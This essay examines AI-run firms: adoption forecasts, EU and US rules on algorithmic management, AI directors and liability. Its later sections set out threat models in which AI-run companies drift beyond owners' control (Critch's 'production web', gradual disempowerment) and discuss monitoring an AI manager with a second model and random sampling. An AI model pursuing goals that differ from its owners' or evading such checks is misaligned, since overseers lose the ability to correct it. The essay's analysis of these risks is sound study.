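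In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. AI might speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't think such obstacles are permanent, and want researchers to ask how trials could become faster. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took time to spread.

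They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers clearly rejected AI research papers written by frontier agents. Much of management is similarly open-ended. For example, nobody can test a five-year strategy the way they can test a program.

Forecasts of what AI can do, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Leading forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The heads of AI companies, however, were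 somewhat too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

But most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. His evidence that capabilities have arrived sooner than people expected is therefore compatible with the view of Kapoor and colleagues.

Organisational change may hold back new firms less than old ones. To adopt AI managers, a company with 10,000 employees has to rewrite procedures, retrain people and persuade managers to help abolish their own jobs. A start-up that has used AI managers from its first day avoids this work. It still needs customers, money and permits, but if these are easy to get, it can grow without waiting for incumbents to reorganise. New York's taxi market, for example, changed without its taxi companies having to transform themselves. Where newcomers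 cannot easily enter, the pace of change will depend much more on how fast existing organisations adapt.

### Adoption so far and the most exposed industries

People use AI at work much more often than they let it run anything. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 per cent, and he thinks it could assist with 12 per cent by 2027. If he means the end of 2027, and the share keeps following the same kind of S-shaped curve, AI would assist with half of work tasks by late 2032. But this measures help with tasks, such as improving an email, which employees can get from AI while still working for a human boss.

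Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey of workers by the accounting firm PwC, in which 14 per cent used generative AI every day and 6 per cent used AI agents. Neither figure measures AI-run firms' share of any large industry, which is probably still far below 1 per cent. How long these firms take to reach 1 per cent could matter as much as anything that happens after that.

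AI-run firms seem most likely to displace human-run ones in industries where firms need little capital and already do their work on computers, and where customers can quickly check the results and switch suppliers. Routine programming, translation, bookkeeping and online customer support fit this description. Of these, AI has changed programming the most so far, and a new AI-run software firm could rent everything it needs. But human-run competitors in these industries can also adopt AI quickly, so the newcomers' lead might be short, and customers might get most of the benefit through lower prices.

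Human-run shops and restaurants are harder to displace. Demand forecasting and stock control are easy to copy across a thousand branches, but each branch needs a lease, somebody to unpack deliveries and enough people walking past. A large chain could adopt an AI manager for all its branches sooner than Andon Labs could open a thousand shops.

Hospitals, builders, airlines and electricity companies look least likely to lose their markets to AI-run newcomers, because their assets are expensive and their mistakes can kill people. But some of them could gain a lot from better coordination. An airline, for example, has to schedule aircraft, crews, gates and repairs. It might hand much of this work to an AI manager within a few years while keeping the same planes and crews.

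## Who would answer for AI-run firms, and who would control them?

An airline that lets an AI manager draw up its rosters still employs its pilots, and they can still sue the airline. Their right to information about the AI's decisions depends on the country and the kind of work. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, and the strictest of them protect people who find work through apps.

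### The right to be dismissed by a person

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed workers as well as employees. By a worker's first day, the platform has to explain in writing which decisions its software makes or supports, what data it uses and how much weight it gives to the main factors. For example, a ride-hailing company has to tell drivers if turning down rides means they will get fewer offers.

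The platform must also have enough trained staff to oversee the software, with authority to override it, and must not punish them for doing so. It must not use its automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while the worker is off duty.

Only a human may restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The worker is entitled to written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and to a contact person with whom to discuss it. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. Under these rules, Stephen Normandin, the Amazon driver in Phoenix whose scores fell because of locked gates, could have explained the problem to a contact person. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

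Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Eight states, including Germany, had not yet published a draft. Lithuania also met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), bringing the total to four of the 27 states.

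The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until their own country has written it into law. The European Commission can take late governments to court, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for delays with a directive on whistle-blowers, Human Rights Watch notes. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, is not surprised that countries with recent or coming elections missed the deadline. She is more worried that the Czech Republic will use the new law to weaken workers' protection in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

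### When a human signature counts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers every kind of employer. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employer can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the employer must provide safeguards, which may include the right to bring in a human and to challenge the decision, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

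The word "solely" gives companies a reason to have an employee approve whatever the software proposes. Uber argued in an Amsterdam court that its staff had reviewed the decisions to deactivate several drivers. In April 2023 the appeal court found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023), so the decisions counted as solely automated. Three of the four drivers won their claim that Uber had wrongly refused them information, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber did not comply, and in October the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

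An employee who has to review 400 proposed dismissals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, barely enough to read the software's summary. If he approves all 400, a court could reasonably conclude that the software made the decisions. An AI manager makes such reviews harder to judge, because it can give the reviewer a fluent and persuasive case for every dismissal.

The Commission has proposed weakening Article 22 as part of a wider revision of digital law. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states' governments dropped that change from an early compromise text. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the governments have since agreed their negotiating position on the other GDPR changes, but these are not yet law.

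### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act classifies many AI systems used in employment as high-risk, including those that select applicants, evaluate workers, or help decide on promotions and dismissals. One example in the European Commission's *Employment* is a scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality and past refusals, then gives the most important shifts to the best performers. Another is a tutoring platform whose software suspends any tutor who scores below 4 out of 5 three weeks in a row, and closes the account if the low ratings persist. The Commission treats closing the account as termination because the tutor can no longer work.

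An employer that uses a high-risk system will have to tell workers about it in advance and make sure that people oversee it. Workers will be able to ask for an explanation of decisions that relied on it. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025), in *AI at Work*, point out that the employer does not have to change a decision after explaining it, and that regulators do not have to investigate a worker's complaint. A developer can declare that its system poses no significant risk, which exempts it from most of the obligations.

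The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Since February 2025, the EU has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Mona, the AI in charge of the Stockholm café, will probably count as high-risk if it is still evaluating baristas at the end of 2027.

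Ordinary employers will still have some freedom. A scheduling program that follows simple fixed rules may not count as AI, and a company can obey privacy law while setting targets that exhaust its staff. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* therefore calls for common rights in every sector and for collective bargaining over how such systems work. The Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that would cover algorithmic management, and the commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to adopt the proposal in early December 2026.

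### A veto in California

American workers' rights depend largely on their state. In 2025 California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Employers that relied mainly on software would have needed a person to review the software's output and other evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools.

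States have had more success with narrower laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and has banned them from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. A California law in force since 2022 makes large warehouse operators disclose their quotas and bans quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. Both rules apply whether a person or an AI sets the quota. In 2024, Colorado passed a broader AI law that covered employment, but later postponed it.

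### Must a director be a human being?

Employment law assumes there is an employer to sue. Company law determines who answers for that employer, and in most places it still requires a person to be involved. Delaware, where more than half of America's listed companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being. Britain requires at least one human director. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board, but VITAL was never legally a director.

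These rules don't stop an AI from running a company in practice. A board can delegate most decisions, and a company could appoint one human director who approves everything its AI proposes. That director would take some personal risk. Delaware's courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, although shareholders rarely win cases on this ground. A director who never checked what the AI was doing would be more vulnerable to such a case than most.

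Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way to remove people from a firm altogether. A founder would set up a limited liability company (LLC), an American type of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules. As the only member, she would sign an operating agreement committing the company to do whatever a particular program decides, give the company some money, and then withdraw. The company would then have no members, but it could still own property, sign contracts and go to court, so the software could act through it without needing legal rights of its own.

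The main legal objection is that a company without members normally has to close. A model law that many states have adopted gives the company 90 days to find a new member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about AI regulation, replied in 2018 that lawmakers never intended to allow companies without members, and that courts should not read the statutes as allowing them. The question has apparently never reached a court.

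Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought Bayern's method could work and saw that as the problem. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he warned that criminals could use such companies, since nobody could imprison the software. He also doubted that states would close the loophole, because they compete for the fees that companies pay to incorporate. If a company with $10,000 in the bank causes $1 million of damage, its victims can recover at most 1 per cent of their losses from it. That can happen with human-run companies too, but a court can sometimes make their owners or managers pay personally.

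Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws would not clearly block Bayern's method, in which the company is the legal person and the AI only makes its decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addresses the method more directly, since it would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as directors, officers or managers. The simplest fix would be to require every company to have at least one human member or director whom a court could locate.

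### Who answered for the dismissal at Andon Market

None of these puzzles arose when Luna recommended dismissing a worker at Andon Market. Andon Labs was the worker's legal employer, so a discrimination claim, for instance, would have been against the company, not Luna.

A company cannot easily escape liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

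Andon Labs' staff had prompted the recommendation they reviewed, so their review would probably count as more than symbolic by the Amsterdam court's standard, though that court's rulings do not apply in California. If Luna managed 1,000 shops and proposed 50 dismissals a day, the reviewers would know much less about each one. Andon Labs would still be liable, but it could no longer be sure of catching a bad decision before it took effect.

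### What the owners of an AI-run firm could know

Liability gives owners a reason to control an AI manager, but they also have to know what it is doing. In the earlier example, a company's 5,000 employees write 10 million words a day, or 2.5 billion in a working year. If its board meets four times a year and reads 100,000 words before each meeting, the directors see 400,000 words a year. A human chief executive who did nothing but read could get through about 30 million, or 75 times as much as the board. An AI chief executive could read all 2.5 billion, or 6,250 times as much as the board.

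An AI is useful as a manager because it can handle so much information, but this also makes it harder for its owners to keep track of what it does. The AI would write most of what the board reads. Even if it never lied, it would have to leave out nearly everything, and the directors would have no independent sense of what mattered.

Boards today also learn from people who disagree with the chief executive, such as a finance director who resigns or an engineer who talks to a journalist. In 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman about the accounting that later brought the company down. In a fully automated firm run by copies of one model, every potential whistle-blower might share the chief executive's view of what is acceptable.

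Owners could judge the AI by its profits, as many shareholders judge managers now. But some mistakes show up in profits only after years, and harm to other people may never show up there. Owners may also not want to look further while profits are good.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described in 2021 how an economy of AI-run firms might escape human control. His story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their entire job, including settling conflicts between staff. Companies that automate further can negotiate and deliver faster, so others copy them or lose business.

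Automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with one another, because human-run firms are too slow. Critch calls this network the "production web", and its companies can together make nearly everything they need. Each company pursues a goal, such as increasing its output, that is close to what people want but not the same. People benefit at first, and governments hesitate to interfere with companies that perform so well. By the time people realise that the web is using up resources they need and machines don't, such as clean water and farmland, they depend on it too much to stop it.

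No single AI has to plan this. Critch thinks the process would be hard to stop because it does not depend on any particular company. If one board insisted on understanding every decision, its company would slow down and a less careful rival would take its customers.

For the story to hold, AI-run firms must have a large competitive advantage in heavy industry, where expensive equipment tends to slow newcomers down. Robots must become good enough to maintain mines and power stations without people. The companies' goals must also differ from what their owners want, or the owners must be unable to correct them. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, questioned this last condition in his exchange with Critch. He argued that if each AI really served its owners, it would warn them about where the economy was heading and help them coordinate. Critch replied, in effect, that making each AI obey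 its owner does not by itself solve problems between owners, just as fishing fleets can exhaust a fishery even though every captain follows his owner's orders.

The danger is that companies could produce increasingly for their own expansion rather than for anyone's use. Trade between companies is not in itself a sign of this drift. A steelworks may never sell anything to a consumer, but its steel ends up in washing machines and flats.

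### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend the argument beyond companies. They observe that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems could not function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can strike, emigrate, refuse orders or stop buying, and the possibility of this gives them influence even when they don't do it.

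If AI does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to accommodate people. People who lose influence in one area could then find it harder to resist losing it in another. Companies that no longer need workers could spend profits lobbying for laws that suit them, while AI-written media made the change seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of states that live on oil revenue. Governments that do not depend on taxing their citizens are often less responsive to what citizens want.

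This argument assumes that AI would replace people in far more than management, including most jobs in government and the armed forces, though it doesn't require AI systems to seek power or companies to become self-sufficient. It also assumes that people's influence comes largely from being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a large share of their budgets on them, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong. These examples suggest that people can keep their rights when the economy depends less on their work. But Norway still relies on human officials, police and soldiers, so the examples don't show how well rights would hold up if the state needed almost nobody.

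### What owners, customers and governments could still do

A company's owners can replace an AI manager more easily than a human one, because it has no employment contract and no allies on the board. Andon Labs could switch Luna to another model tomorrow. Replacement works well as long as owners can tell that something is wrong and have an alternative, but less well if the company no longer employs anyone who understands the business, or if the new model comes from the same developer and has the same faults. Critch also points out that owners who choose a more cautious AI may lose business to rivals who don't.

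Customers also have some control, since even a chain of automated companies normally has to sell to somebody in the end. But a growing economy can devote much of its output to building more factories and data centres. Suppose people consume 70 per cent of what an economy produces. If output then grows by 20 per cent a year and consumption by 5 per cent, people will consume about 63 per cent more after ten years, but their share of output will have fallen to 18 per cent. They would be richer but have less say over what companies make. Owners could reverse the decline in that share by taking larger dividends and spending them. People who had lost their wages to AI would need shares or public payments to have any influence as customers.

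Governments have stronger tools, because companies need land, electricity, permits and courts to enforce their contracts. The Stockholm police stopped Mona's plan for outdoor tables just by sending back the application. A state can tax a power station or a data centre that cannot move abroad, and it can refuse to license an insurer that has no human director. But governments act slowly. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI at work by 16 months, and in that time a company that doubles in size every year would grow to about two and a half times its original size. If a few AI-run companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, its government might also become reluctant to offend them, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

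Owners can also use AI to check on an AI manager. Their board could have a second model read all of the company's messages for about $107 a day. The second model should come from a different developer and work from original records, not the manager's summaries. It should also compare those records with evidence the manager cannot alter, such as bank statements and an inventory count. But models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and the board would still have to trust the second model.

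Directors can test both systems by examining a random sample of decisions themselves. If 1 per cent of an AI's decisions are seriously wrong, and the directors can recognise a bad one, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one decision in 100,000 is seriously wrong, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. Sampling can reveal recurring faults, such as closing complaints without solving them, but it will almost certainly miss a single decision that could ruin the company. To guard against such decisions, owners need limits that apply before a decision takes effect, such as requiring the bank to refuse any payment above a set amount until a person approves it.
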